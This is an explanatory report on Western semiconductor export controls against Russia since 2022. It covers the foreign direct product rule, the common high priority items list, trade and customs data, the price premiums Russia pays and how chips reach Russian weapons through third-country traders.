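# Semiconductor export controls on Russia since 2022: leakage, effects and escalation

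## What was banned, and how the ban reaches chips made outside the United States

Semiconductor export controls on Russia are laws that forbid companies from selling computer chips or chipmaking machines to Russia without a government licence. The United States introduced its controls on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and 38 other jurisdictions have committed to similar rules. Researchers call these governments the sanctions coalition. Their policy is an example of chip denial, a deliberate attempt to stop a state from obtaining semiconductors or the means to make them. Russia has nuclear weapons and buys most of its chips abroad. Some restricted goods have always reached Russia despite the controls, which this report calls leakage. Most of the dispute over the policy is about how much leakage there is and how much harm it does.

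### The chips in question

Most of the chips that matter in this war are ordinary. A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip, with its own processor and memory, that reads sensors and drives motors in a washing machine or a drone's wing. A digital signal processor does fast, repetitive arithmetic on a stream of measurements such as a radio signal. Programmable logic is a grid of general-purpose circuits that the buyer configures with software, which suits weapons makers who need special circuitry in quantities too small to justify a custom chip. Memory chips hold programs and maps. Power parts turn the output of a battery or generator into the steady voltages that the other components need.

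AI processors, such as the data-centre GPUs of the American firm Nvidia, are chips built to train or run AI models, and are mostly used in data centres. One can cost tens of thousands of dollars, while a microcontroller may cost two or three.

Engineers label each generation of chipmaking by its process node, a figure in nanometres that gets smaller with each new generation. Weapons mostly use old nodes, for three reasons. Steering a missile takes little computing power by modern standards. A weapon stays in production for decades, and its designers are reluctant to requalify a circuit board that works. Ordinary commercial chips are also cheap, and distributors all over the world stock them.

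The Orlan-10, a Russian drone that finds targets for artillery, is a fair example of how Russian military equipment uses ordinary Western chips. *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls* (Feldstein and Brauer, 2024) reports that its generator contains a Texas Instruments chip of a type common in heating and air-conditioning systems. The flight controller and satellite-navigation module contain components from the Swiss companies STMicroelectronics and U-blox. The drone also has several microcircuits from Freescale, whose products go into weather stations and washing machines, and its Russian-made navigation receiver uses a chip from the American company Analog Devices. Military-grade chips tolerate more heat but are harder to get, so Russian engineers use ordinary ones and add heat sinks and insulation. Feldstein and Brauer propose calling such parts "omni-use", because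 "dual-use", the usual term for goods with both civilian and military applications, understates how common they are.

The same model of chip goes into appliances and weapons, so finding one in a tank does not show that anybody took it out of a dishwasher. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told Congress of Ukrainian reports that captured Russian equipment was full of chips from dishwashers and refrigerators. The story was often cited as a sign of Russian desperation, but it may not be one.

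### What Russia bought before 2022

Russia imported about $1.25 billion of integrated circuits and about $400 million of other semiconductor devices in 2020, according to trade figures in *Can Russia Rebuild Its Tech Sector with China's Help?* (Shagina and Kilcrease, 2022). These sums are small compared with the world chip trade, which in itself makes the imports harder to cut off.

Russian industry could not fill the gap. Shagina and Kilcrease write that Mikron, the leading Russian chipmaker, has mastered the 180- and 90-nanometre nodes, though not for mass production. Feldstein and Brauer put Russian factories at 65 nanometres, about fifteen years behind the United States. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, was by then preparing for 2-nanometre production. Two Russian firms, Baikal Electronics and MCST, designed their own processors but relied on factories in Taiwan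 to make them.

Estimates of where Russia's imported chips came from depend on how the chips are counted. Shagina and Kilcrease trace nearly a third of Russia's imported chips in 2021 to China, 14 percent to Malaysia, 12.6 percent to Taiwan and 11 percent to Vietnam, and suspect that the Malaysian and Vietnamese shares reflect the packaging of chips fabricated elsewhere. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a study from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) use data reported by exporting countries and find that the most sensitive chips came mainly from the Netherlands. The findings probably differ because a chip made in Asia may reach Russia from a European distributor's warehouse.

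Dutch shipments ran at about $20 million a month in 2021, then jumped to $63 million in December, two months before the invasion. Risinger and colleagues read the jump as an attempt to stockpile. Shagina and Kilcrease had concluded that industry did not see the controls coming, because Russian carmakers and other manufacturers ran short so quickly. Both may be right, since the December buyers may not have warned the carmakers, but a one-month spike is weak evidence of planned stockpiling.

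### From the controls of 2014 to those of 2022

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States and its partners froze assets, required licences for sales to certain Russian organisations and placed special controls on equipment for certain industries. Risinger and colleagues describe the long-term development of Russian oil and gas as the main target. Before 2022, exporters usually needed no licence to sell ordinary commercial chips to ordinary Russian buyers.

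The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, set out the new restrictions in *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022). The rule required a licence to send Russia anything in seven of the ten categories of the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of sensitive goods. Those seven include electronics, computers, telecommunications, navigation and aerospace, and the rule covered low-grade items in them that had previously needed no licence. BIS said it would apply a "policy of denial" to applications, with case-by-case review for a few purposes, including flight safety, humanitarian needs and supplies to the Russian subsidiaries of Western companies.

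The same rule extended US control to foreign-made goods through one provision for Russia as a whole and a stricter one for 49 military buyers on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which nobody may export controlled goods without a licence. BIS expected about 350 extra licence applications a year from its new requirement for goods already under US jurisdiction and 2,000 from the country-wide provision on foreign-made goods, which suggests that the latter was the bigger change.

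BIS did not at first intend a general embargo. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, described the economy-wide rules that March as letting purely commercial goods through while stopping even low-level technology with a possible military use. That distinction has since weakened. BIS extended the controls to Belarus in March 2022. In September 2022 it made organisations outside Russia, including in China, eligible for the stricter treatment applied to military buyers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Russia and Belarus Expanded*. It brought occupied Crimea under the country-wide provision in May 2023. The rules now also cover long schedules of industrial goods, luxury goods and business software. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the agency as relatively inactive since early 2025 compared with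 the preceding four years. The EU, meanwhile, has continued to add measures, most recently trade restrictions on 15 Russian entities in November 2026.

### Who joined

Russia could block joint action in the obvious forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, because this 42-member agreement on dual-use exports works by consensus and Russia is a member. The United States therefore assembled a coalition outside it. To encourage countries to join, it offered to exempt those that adopted substantially similar controls from the US rules on foreign-made goods. These countries would police their own exporters under their own laws.

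The first exemptions, in the rule of 24 February, went to the 27 EU states, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. South Korea followed in March 2022, and Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein in April. Taiwan was added last, in February 2023. TSMC had said at the outset that it would comply, but Shagina and Kilcrease note that the Taiwanese government had still not formally adopted matching controls in June 2022. Including Taiwan, the list in eCFR's *Embargoes and Other Special Controls*, the regularly updated official text of the US rules, has 38 names. Singapore is not among them, although Risinger and colleagues count it in the coalition because it restricts exports to Russia.

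Coalition members agreed to deny Russia every dual-use item on their own control lists, and several went further. In March 2022 the EU barred European companies from supplying Baikal and MCST with listed dual-use goods or related technical help. Britain put both firms and Mikron on its own list, which mattered because Russian designers depended on licences from Arm, the British company whose processor architecture much of the industry uses. In April the EU added advanced semiconductors and sensitive machinery to its bans. The coalition was home to the leading chip designers and factories and nearly all the makers of advanced chipmaking equipment, but it did not include China, Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates.

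### The foreign direct product rule

US export controls ordinarily apply to items in the United States, American-made items anywhere, and foreign products with enough controlled American content. A chip designed in Europe and made in Taiwan may contain nothing American, so the foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions* dates the original foreign direct product rule to May 1959. For decades the rule covered only a narrow set of items with national-security classifications. BIS later widened it to keep chips from the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer Huawei, and in 2022 applied the widened rule to Russia as a whole.

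Suppose a European company designs a microcontroller, TSMC makes it in Taiwan partly on American machines, and a distributor in Hong Kong stocks it. If a buyer in Moscow orders it, the conditions in BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* and the exemption for coalition members determine whether the distributor needs permission from the US government.

A chip made outside the United States meets the rule's production test if it is the "direct product" of US software or technology on the control list, for instance because European engineers designed it with listed American software. It also meets the test if the factory, or any "major component" of it, is the direct product of such software or technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One American machine on the production line can therefore be enough, as can a Japanese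 machine built with listed American technology. Because American firms dominate chipmaking equipment and design software, Shagina and Kilcrease call the rule an effective chokepoint for nearly all chips made anywhere.

Whether the ban reaches a foreign-made chip also depends on the type of chip. Goods under US jurisdiction that are not on the control list are labelled EAR99. The country-wide rule of February 2022 excluded foreign-made EAR99 goods, so the simplest foreign-made chips were restricted only if they were going to one of the 49 military buyers. A year later BIS began to list goods by customs code as well, and *Supplement No. 7 to Part 746* now includes all four codes for integrated circuits, which cover even a simple microcontroller.

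For the rule to apply, there must also be "knowledge" that the chip is going to Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea, or into certain parts and equipment made in or bound for those places. US regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by deliberately ignoring warning signs. But suppose TSMC delivers the chips to the European designer, which sells ten thousand of them to Hong Kong, and everyone believes they are for the appliance trade. Neither company needs a US licence under this rule, because the requirement arises only when the order comes from Moscow.

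The last factor is where the chip ships from. If TSMC shipped it directly from Taiwan to Russia, or the designer shipped it from a warehouse in Rotterdam, the coalition exemption would apply and Taiwanese or EU law would govern the sale. Hong Kong has no exemption, so the distributor must apply to BIS for a license, which BIS will almost certainly refuse.

The stricter companion rule applies if the customer or any intermediary is one of the military buyers marked on the Entity List. It has covered EAR99 goods from the beginning, and BIS denies every licence application. Shagina and Kilcrease remark that it bars these organisations from receiving even a pencil made with US equipment. The rule now also covers procurement firms that BIS judges likely to divert goods to the Russian or Belarusian arms industry.

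A Hong Kong trading company may ignore these legal limits. TSMC has a strong reason to comply, because a violation could cut it off from the American equipment and software it needs to run its factories. A trader with a rented office and a bank account has much less to lose. The US government can put it on the Entity List or threaten its bank with secondary sanctions, which are penalties on firms in third countries for dealing with Russia. The rule therefore puts the most pressure on the companies that depend most on American technology, but these are at the start of the supply chain, where nobody yet knows that a given chip will end up in Russia.

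### The common high priority list

Thousands of products fall under these controls, and customs officers and banks cannot watch them all equally closely. BIS, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom therefore drew up a shorter list of what Russian weapons makers most want. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) identifies 50 product types, called common high priority (CHP) items, by their six-digit codes in the Harmonized System, which customs services use worldwide. The list grew from nine codes in May 2023 to 45 by that September and 50 in February 2024. It is a guide to risk rather than a separate ban, since other rules already required a licence for these goods.

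BIS speaks of four tiers but splits the third and fourth, which makes six.

| Tier | Codes | Contents | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits | Critical to precision-guided weapons; Russia lacks domestic production; few manufacturers worldwide |
| 2 | 5 | Communications and radio-navigation equipment, capacitors, other electrical parts | Russia may have some production but prefers coalition suppliers |
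| 3.A | 16 | Diodes, transistors, connectors, antennas, cameras and other electronics | Used in Russian weapons; wider range of suppliers |
| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, optical sights, aircraft parts, navigation instruments | Mechanical and other parts used in Russian weapons |
| 4.A | 11 | Chipmaking machines, printed circuits, test instruments | Needed to make and test electronics |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Needed to machine metal precisely |

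The four tier 1 codes are 8542.31 for processors and controllers (including microcontrollers and signal processors), 8542.32 for memories, 8542.33 for amplifiers and 8542.39 for all other integrated circuits. Individual power transistors are in tier 3.A, because in customs terms a single transistor is not an integrated circuit.

Customs codes are useful because they appear on shipping documents everywhere, including in countries whose officials have never read the US control list. But the codes are broad. Code 8542.31 covers a two-dollar microcontroller and also an AI processor worth ten thousand times as much, if the processor is shipped as a bare chip. Trade figures for the code therefore show the dollar value of the chips but little about their capability. The tier 1 criterion of few manufacturers is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a great many companies sell these chips.

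### What the controls were for

The threat of sanctions was meant to deter the invasion. The US government had announced that a further attack on Ukraine would bring comprehensive measures with "significant consequences". Deterrence had failed by the time BIS published its rule, and officials then gave two other purposes, often together.

One aim of the controls was to weaken Russia's ability to wage its war against Ukraine, as the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) puts it in *What are EU sanctions against Russia?* According to Risinger and colleagues, the main contrast with 2014 is that the later controls sought a more immediate effect on Russia's capacity to fight and then to rebuild its forces.

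The other was to set Russia back technologically. President Biden, as quoted by Feldstein and Brauer, wanted the sanctions to undo Russia's military modernisation, damage its most important industries and leave the country less able "to compete in a high-tech 21st-century economy". BIS wrote in 2022 of restricting what Russia needs "to project power and fulfill its strategic ambitions", a goal not tied to any particular battlefield. Writing that June, Shagina and Kilcrease saw long-term erosion as the policy's purpose and thought the early disruption had come sooner than expected. By June 2024, BIS (2024) had combined the two aims, giving its objective as undermining the Russian and Belarusian industrial bases and their ability to continue supporting military aggression.

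The same evidence can count as failure by one standard and success by the other. Suppose Russia obtains every microcontroller its missile factories want through Hong Kong, at twice the old price. The controls have then made Russia pay more but done little to reduce the number of missiles falling on Ukraine. They may still be holding back Russian technology fairly well, since Russia doesn't learn to make chips by buying finished ones, and the ban on chipmaking equipment may still be effective. The reverse could also happen. A shortage that halted missile production for six months in 2022 would have helped Ukraine a great deal, even if Russian industry had recovered completely by 2030.

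The two aims also call for different measurements, and officials set no numerical target for either. Harm to the war effort should show up within months in weapons output, the parts inside recovered weapons and the prices Russia pays for chips. Measuring that harm requires an estimate of what Russia would have produced without the controls. Technological decline takes a decade or more to judge, based on the process nodes Russian factories can reach and the systems Russian designers have had to abandon.

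## What trade data show about Russia's chip imports and the prices it pays

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics after the invasion, so outsiders have to estimate its chip imports indirectly. One method uses mirror data, the exports to Russia that its trading partners report. Bruegel's *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022) combines such figures from 38 countries and covers about 80 percent of Russian trade. The KSE Institute's quarterly trackers use the same method for the 50 common high priority (CHP) product types, drawing on a UN database and Chinese and Taiwanese customs figures. Risinger and colleagues estimate that the KSE data cover 97 to 98 percent of Russia's imports.

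The other method uses Russian customs records of individual shipments. Researchers obtained these through unofficial channels, but the records have been incomplete since 2023.

Mirror data show that Russia's CHP imports fell by more than half for an extended period, while Russian records show that imports in 2023 were only about 10 percent below their pre-invasion level. The KSE Institute published both findings, so the researchers' politics explain little of the gap.

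### What Russia's suppliers report

CHP imports fell to well under half their earlier average as soon as the controls took effect, according to the April 2026 tracker by Risinger and colleagues. They partly recovered in late 2022 as Chinese companies sold more, but have never returned to the pre-war level. Imports stayed below that level while Russian arms factories were expanding and presumably wanted more of these goods.

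Direct sales from the sanctions coalition have almost ended. Exports from Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland, previously the coalition's largest sellers, collapsed immediately. South Korea and Taiwan continued to report substantial sales until early 2023. China supplied 25 to 30 percent of Russia's CHP imports before the war and now supplies about 75 percent, and more in some months.

OSW, a Warsaw research centre, counts $1.9 billion of direct Chinese CHP exports to Russia in the first half of 2025, or roughly $320 million a month. That was about 7 percent less than a year earlier. If China supplied three-quarters of the total, Russia imported a little over $400 million a month from all reported sources.

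Chinese companies replaced only some of the supplies Russia had lost, even though China's share grew. They replaced the lost supplies of static converters, which turn one form of electric current into another, and China accounted for 95 percent of reported exports of these to Russia in 2025. In parts for radio and radar equipment, Risinger and colleagues find that China's share rose from 39 to 81 percent while the value of its sales fell by more than half. Russia's total imports under that trade code must therefore have fallen by at least three-quarters.

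Chips follow a different pattern from the rest of the list. Hong Kong has replaced the Netherlands as Russia's largest supplier of tier 1 goods, the integrated circuits. The April tracker describes Hong Kong's monthly sales as too small to make up for even the lost Dutch sales. According to the July tracker, however, Hong Kong took over the volumes that coalition countries had supplied of processors and of "other" integrated circuits, a residual category. *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) also describes Hong Kong's share of these chips as rising. Much of Hong Kong's chip business is re-export (selling imported goods on to other countries), so many of these chips are probably Western products.

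Imports of bearings, optical parts and similar goods in tier 3.B have probably fallen only slightly. Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand took over much of that trade, and Kazakhstan and Thailand have not published recent figures.

Computer-controlled machine tools are the only tier in which Russia's imports have risen since 2022. Russia had bought nearly all of them from coalition countries, which are home to the world's leading makers, but switched to Chinese ones as it expanded arms production. *China's militarily-sensitive exports to Russia are evolving* (Webster 2024) found that Chinese sales of these tools had fallen from a peak by autumn 2024 but were still worth about three times the pre-war level. It also found that Chinese exports of tier 4.A goods, the equipment for making and testing electronics, surged that summer. The surge is consistent with the KSE finding because Webster counted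 only Chinese sales, while the KSE figures also reflect the coalition sales that Russia lost.

The KSE series is complete only to October 2025, and trade has picked up since then. *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026), from the Bank of Finland Institute for Emerging Economies (BOFIT), reports that China's exports to Russia grew by more than 20 percent in the first half of 2026, and its exports of electrical equipment by 32 percent. Electrical equipment includes many household goods, so the increase may have little to do with chips.

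### What Russian customs recorded

*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) uses Russian records that identify the producer, country of manufacture, seller, place of dispatch and Russian buyer. It puts Russia's imports of high priority goods, defined by the 45 product codes then listed, at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023.

| Period | Average monthly imports |
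|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion |
| October to December 2021 alone | $1.59 billion |
| March to July 2022 | $565 million |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion |
| January to October 2023 | $932 million |

The 10 percent fall is the difference between the first and last rows. However, the last figure does not match the total, since $8.77 billion over ten months is $877 million a month, which would make the fall about 16 percent.

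The comparison also depends heavily on the last three months of 2021, when imports were unusually high. Excluding those months lowers the baseline average to about $890 million a month, and by that measure imports had recovered completely in 2023.

Bilousova and colleagues attribute the high figures to preparation for war and the expected controls. These figures are better evidence of stockpiling than the December jump in Dutch chip sales, because they cover the whole list and stayed high for three months. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, a study from the French research centre CEPII, found a similar spike in the goods that the coalition later restricted. The extra purchases came to about $2.1 billion. From March to July 2022, imports fell short of the ordinary level by a total of about $1.6 billion. If most of the extra goods went into warehouses, they could have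 supplied many factories through the worst months. But some were probably smartphones for the New Year, since the list includes phones, and the pandemic had made trade irregular throughout 2021.

Semiconductors made up less than a quarter of the $8.77 billion. Communications equipment was the largest category, at 31 percent. Bilousova and colleagues also tracked a broader set of 485 detailed codes they considered critical to the arms industry, which left out phones and added car parts, among other changes. In 2023, imports of these goods were 29 percent below the earlier average, so consumer electronics may account for some of the recovery in the official list.

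China's 75 percent share in the mirror data includes goods from coalition companies, because a Texas Instruments chip that a Shenzhen distributor sends to Moscow counts as a Chinese export. The records show that coalition countries shipped less than 5 percent of the high priority goods that reached Russia in 2023, and firms based there sold about 10 percent. But factories in the coalition made 21 percent of the goods, and companies with headquarters there were responsible for at least 44 percent.

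### Why the two results differ

Some of the difference may be real change, because the Russian records end in October 2023 and the trackers cover two more years, during which the United States and the EU put much more pressure on intermediaries. The rest comes from how the figures were collected.

The United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level trade figures, so the trackers miss any goods it sells to Russia. This gap probably matters little, since the Emirates shipped only 5 percent of the high priority goods in the 2023 records. The five extra product codes on the later list are unlikely to explain much either.

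Under-reporting is probably more important. Risinger and colleagues compared the UN figures with Russian transaction records and found that exporters report substantially less than the Russian records show, with China and Hong Kong two important sources of the gap. They write that their method "systematically undercounts" circumvention. If exporters had always reported the same share of their sales, say 80 percent, the percentage decline would still be correct. But after 2022 a seller who admitted shipping chips to Russia risked sanctions, so under-reporting has very likely grown, in which case mirror data exaggerate the decline.

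The two sides also value the same shipment differently. An exporting country usually records the price at its own port, while Russian customs includes freight and insurance. Emlinger and Lefebvre find that this gap widened by 3 percent on average after the invasion, but for strategic goods from countries outside the coalition, the ratio of the Russian value to the exporter's value rose by 53 percent. If that applied to the whole list, a 10 percent fall in the Russian records would appear as a fall of about 41 percent in exporters' records. This calculation is crude because the estimate is an average across many trade flows, not a dollar total. Chips are so light that freight alone probably could not add this much to their price. Some traders may be declaring a higher price when the goods arrive in Russia than when they leave China.

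Neither method captures everything. Russian records omit part of the trade within the Eurasian Economic Union, Russia's customs union with Kazakhstan and several other neighbours, so even the $8.77 billion may be too low.

The Russian records are the better evidence for 2023, because importers must declare goods to get them through customs and have no reason to hide them from a government that wants them, while exporters have good reason to conceal the sales. The trackers' figure of "more than half" therefore probably overstates the fall in that year. Nobody has comparable Russian records for 2024 and 2025, so a large fall is plausible but its size is uncertain.

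The sources all show that imports fell by about half in the months after the invasion, that direct shipments from the coalition shrank to a small amount, and that China and Hong Kong became the main suppliers. They also show that Russia has continued to import hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of these goods every month, many of them designed by Western companies. It is unclear from the evidence whether the controls have kept total imports far below the pre-war level.

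### Trade that was never banned

Some goods that reached Russia in 2022 and 2023 were still legal to sell, so counting them as leakage would make enforcement look worse than it was. The ifo Institute's *EU Exports to Russia Down to 37 Percent of Prewar Level* (2024) notes that sanctions covered only 32 percent of the EU's products, and that exporters could send prosecco to Russia but not champagne.

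Even the EU's bans on military goods had gaps. Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* that the bans were less effective in 2022 and 2023 partly because they left out some relevant products. After the EU closed the gaps, direct exports stopped, and the remaining trade went through third countries.

Stars and Stripes (2024) cites an official's estimate that €450 million of high priority goods reached Russia from the EU in the first nine months of 2023, almost a quarter of it directly from Europe. European customs officers could have stopped those direct shipments at the border if they were illegal. Bilousova and colleagues suggest that direct shipments from coalition countries reflected loopholes and permitted exceptions as well as poor enforcement.

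The ifo team estimated the indirect trade in EU goods that reached Russia through other countries. From September 2022 to January 2024, this trade was 13 to 24 percent of the pre-war level of exports, according to bb.lv's *Through which countries does EU military products reach Russia?* (2026). By the last three months of 2024 it had fallen to about 6 percent. De La Feld (2026), in *European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey*, links the decline to the extension of the ban to all 42 categories of military-relevant goods and to stronger action against evasion. The ifo brief itself gives 8 percent, perhaps for a different period. Both figures support the view that total imports fell after the Russian records ended, but they cover only European goods, and more of the companies whose chips Russia wants are American.

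The brief also estimates that the bans on military goods raised the cost of trade by 19 percent, much as a 19 percent tax would. A fully enforced ban would have made the cost prohibitive. *Evading Sanctions* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase at about 27 percent for all sanctioned products and finds that at least 26 percent of pre-war EU exports still arrived through third countries. In its model of world trade, evasion made Russia's loss of income 22 percent smaller than it would have been under perfect enforcement. If evaders had faced only the cost of the detour, the loss would have been just 45 percent of the full-enforcement level, so intermediaries must have faced other substantial costs.

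### How to calculate the price premium

If Russia still gets the goods, the controls may nevertheless make it pay more for them. The usual measure is the price premium, the markup Russia pays over other buyers:

premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price other buyers pay) − 1

A premium of 0% means Russia pays the same as everyone else, 100% means it pays double, and 300% means it pays four times as much.

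Risinger and colleagues calculate a monthly price for each product by dividing the value of the trade by the number of items. Trade records contain many errors, and entering one chip instead of a thousand makes the price look a thousand times too high. The KSE team therefore caps prices at the 90th percentile of world prices for that month. This removes absurd figures but also lowers some genuine prices. If Russia pays extreme prices more often than other buyers, the cap makes its premium look smaller than it is.

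KSE then averages the premiums across products, weighting each by the quantity Russia buys, so cheap parts bought in large numbers can dominate the result. Weighting by value would give more influence to expensive goods and to any remaining pricing errors.

With this method the tracker gives a premium of about 300% on Chinese goods in 2025 but an overall premium below 50% for most of the war. The figures differ this much, even though China supplies three-quarters of the goods, because they compare Russia with different buyers. The first compares what Russia pays China with what China's other customers pay. The second compares what Russia pays all its suppliers with what the rest of the world pays all exporters.

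Suppose Russia buys only two goods, bearings from China and antennas from other countries:

| | Bearings from China | Antennas from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Number Russia buys | 100 | 100 |
| Price Russia pays | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Price China's other customers pay | $1.00 | not applicable |
| Average price other importers pay worldwide | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| Premium over China's other customers | 300% | not applicable |
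| Premium over the world price | 60% | 0% |

Suppose Russia spends $400 on Chinese bearings and $100 on antennas from elsewhere, so China supplies 80% of its imports by value. Russia pays 300% more than China's usual price for the bearings, but only 60% more than the world price, which is higher because other importers also buy expensive German and Japanese bearings. It pays no premium on the antennas. Since Russia buys equal numbers of the two goods, its overall premium is the average of 60% and 0%, or 30%. Weighting by value would raise it to 48%.

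### What Russia pays

Russia already paid more than China's other customers in 2021. Risinger and colleagues suggest that it may have wanted better models, ordered too little to get a discount, or had less bargaining power. Apart from a brief spike when the controls began, this premium did not rise until 2023, when it quickly doubled as Chinese sales grew. The premium did not jump after December 2023, when the United States authorised secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handle payments for the Russian arms industry. The overall premium has fallen recently, but the KSE team has not yet investigated why.

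The 300% figure is a poor guide to chip prices. China's premium is smallest in tier 1 (integrated circuits) and tier 2 (mostly communications equipment), and very high for machine tools, for which Russia has almost no other supplier. The trackers also treat Hong Kong separately from mainland China, so the Chinese premium excludes the main source of Russia's chips, where traders may well charge a large markup.

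Other researchers have measured price changes over time rather than a premium. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that import prices rose by 13 percent on average after the invasion, and by 122 percent for strategic products. They attribute most of the average increase to suppliers, who could take higher profits because they faced less competition after Western companies left.

*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a Bank of Finland study, finds sharp price increases for sanctioned goods, including those from countries that imposed no sanctions. *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025) reports Bank of Finland figures showing that the median price of sanctioned goods from China rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, while the median for those from other countries rose by 9 percent. The 87 percent, which the headline calls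 a markup, is the change in what Russia paid over that period, not the difference between its prices and other buyers'. The article does make that second comparison for Turkey, whose exporters charged Russia 25 to 55 percent more than they charged elsewhere.

Korhonen and Simola conclude that sanctions have effectively limited Russia's access to these goods. Higher prices alone do not establish this, because wartime demand for bearings and radios would raise prices even without sanctions. But if demand were the main cause, Russia would also be importing more. The value of Chinese ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 percent between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13 percent, as one would expect if the controls were restricting supply.

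### From value to quantity

For the war effort, the quantity of chips Russia imports matters more than their value, because a weapons factory needs a certain number whatever they cost. If the value of imports halves while prices rise by half, the quantity falls to one-third of what it was (0.5 ÷ 1.5). With the same price rise, the 10 percent fall in value in the milder 2023 estimate would mean 40 percent fewer goods.

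Calculating the change in the quantity of chips Russia imports from the change in their value requires knowing how much Russia's own prices have risen since before the war. The premium it now pays over other buyers is not enough, because it may have paid a premium before the war too. If Russia paid 20% more than other buyers in 2021 and now pays 50% more, its prices have risen by only 25%, assuming world prices stayed the same. If the value of its imports halved, the quantity would then have fallen by 60%.

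Changes in what Russia buys cause a more serious problem. Suppose it used to import 100 microcontrollers at $2 each and five advanced processors at $80 each, for a total of $600. Prices then rise by half, and Russia stops buying the processors but still buys 100 microcontrollers, now at $3 each. The value of its imports has halved to $300, and the formula correctly shows that, at the old prices, the new purchases would have cost $200, a third of the original total. But the number of chips has fallen only from 105 to 100, and a missile factory that uses only microcontrollers still has all the chips it needs.

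Russia's mix of imports changed considerably. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that before the invasion, goods from sanctioning countries cost on average 78 percent more than goods in the same categories from elsewhere. Because Russia switched to the cheaper suppliers, its average import price rose less than it otherwise would have. The cheaper goods were probably also worse, but customs records don't show quality, such as how many chips fail in the cold.

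Emlinger and Lefebvre also measured quantities directly. In 2023, for 73 percent of high priority product types, Russia's increased purchases from other countries made up for all the volume it lost from sanctioning countries. This is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than half in value, especially if prices doubled. But the figure gives every product type equal weight, so a minor type of connector counts as much as all imported processors. It also covers 2023, when Russian records show imports close to their former level.

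For machine tools, the error could go the other way. The value of Chinese sales to Russia tripled between early 2022 and autumn 2024. If the price per machine also tripled, Russia was getting no more Chinese machines than before, though it may have been paying more for better ones.

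## How restricted chips reach Russia through third countries

A Western chip that ends up in Russia has usually changed hands several times, at least once in a country outside the sanctions coalition. Customs totals do not show the earlier sales. Evidence of them comes from court cases, manufacturers' answers to journalists, and recovered weapons whose parts investigators have matched with Russian shipment records.

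### The parts in one drone

The most detailed public investigation of this trade covers the Geran-2, Russia's version of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, published it in February 2026 with the Belgian newspaper De Tijd, the Kyiv Independent and other partners. They obtained files on recovered drones from HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency. According to The Irish Times' *How Irish electronic components are ending up in Russian attack drones* (2026), the files list about 300 foreign parts. Most come from American and Chinese companies, but more than 100 are European.

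The figure of 300 is for a drone from the Alabuga plant in Tatarstan. The Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond* gives 294 foreign parts for that drone and 112 for one from the Kupol plant in Izhevsk. The Alabuga drone has more Russian-made units, but these contain many American, European, Japanese and Taiwanese components, while Kupol relies more on Chinese parts. Moving production to Russia may therefore increase the number of Western components that Russia has to import.

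Reporters traced the European parts to 19 companies in eight countries, though two of the companies said the components were not theirs. OCCRP's *Made in the EU, Dropped on Kyiv* reports 672 shipments to Russia of sanctioned components made by these companies between January 2024 and March 2025. The shipments came from 178 companies, mostly in China and Hong Kong, an average of fewer than four each. OCCRP found no evidence that any of the manufacturers had broken the law or exported directly to Russia. The count leaves out American components, so the total trade in Geran-2 parts is larger, but the records do not show how many of the 672 shipments went to drone factories.

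A few shipments can supply many weapons. Taoglas, an Irish company, makes a small satellite-navigation antenna, and the Geran-2 drone's navigation unit uses four to eight of these or similar antennas. Russian companies imported 1.3 tonnes of Taoglas antennas in five consignments over the same 15 months. If each antenna weighed nine grams, as the lightest do, the shipments contained about 144,000, enough for 18,000 to 36,000 drones. Russia launched about 34,000 Geran-2s in 2025.

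### From the factory to the weapons plant

Diverted chips typically go from the manufacturer to an authorised distributor, then through one or more trading companies to a Russian importer, which sells them to a weapons plant. Published cases rarely document every sale of a given chip, but together they cover most of the route.

Chip manufacturers know their distributors but often know little about later buyers. US law does not require them to track their products beyond the distributor, according to a New York Times analysis summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia imports US chips crucial for weapons production*. But deliberate ignorance is no defence, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) argues that a company may be breaking the law if it keeps supplying distributors with inadequate controls.

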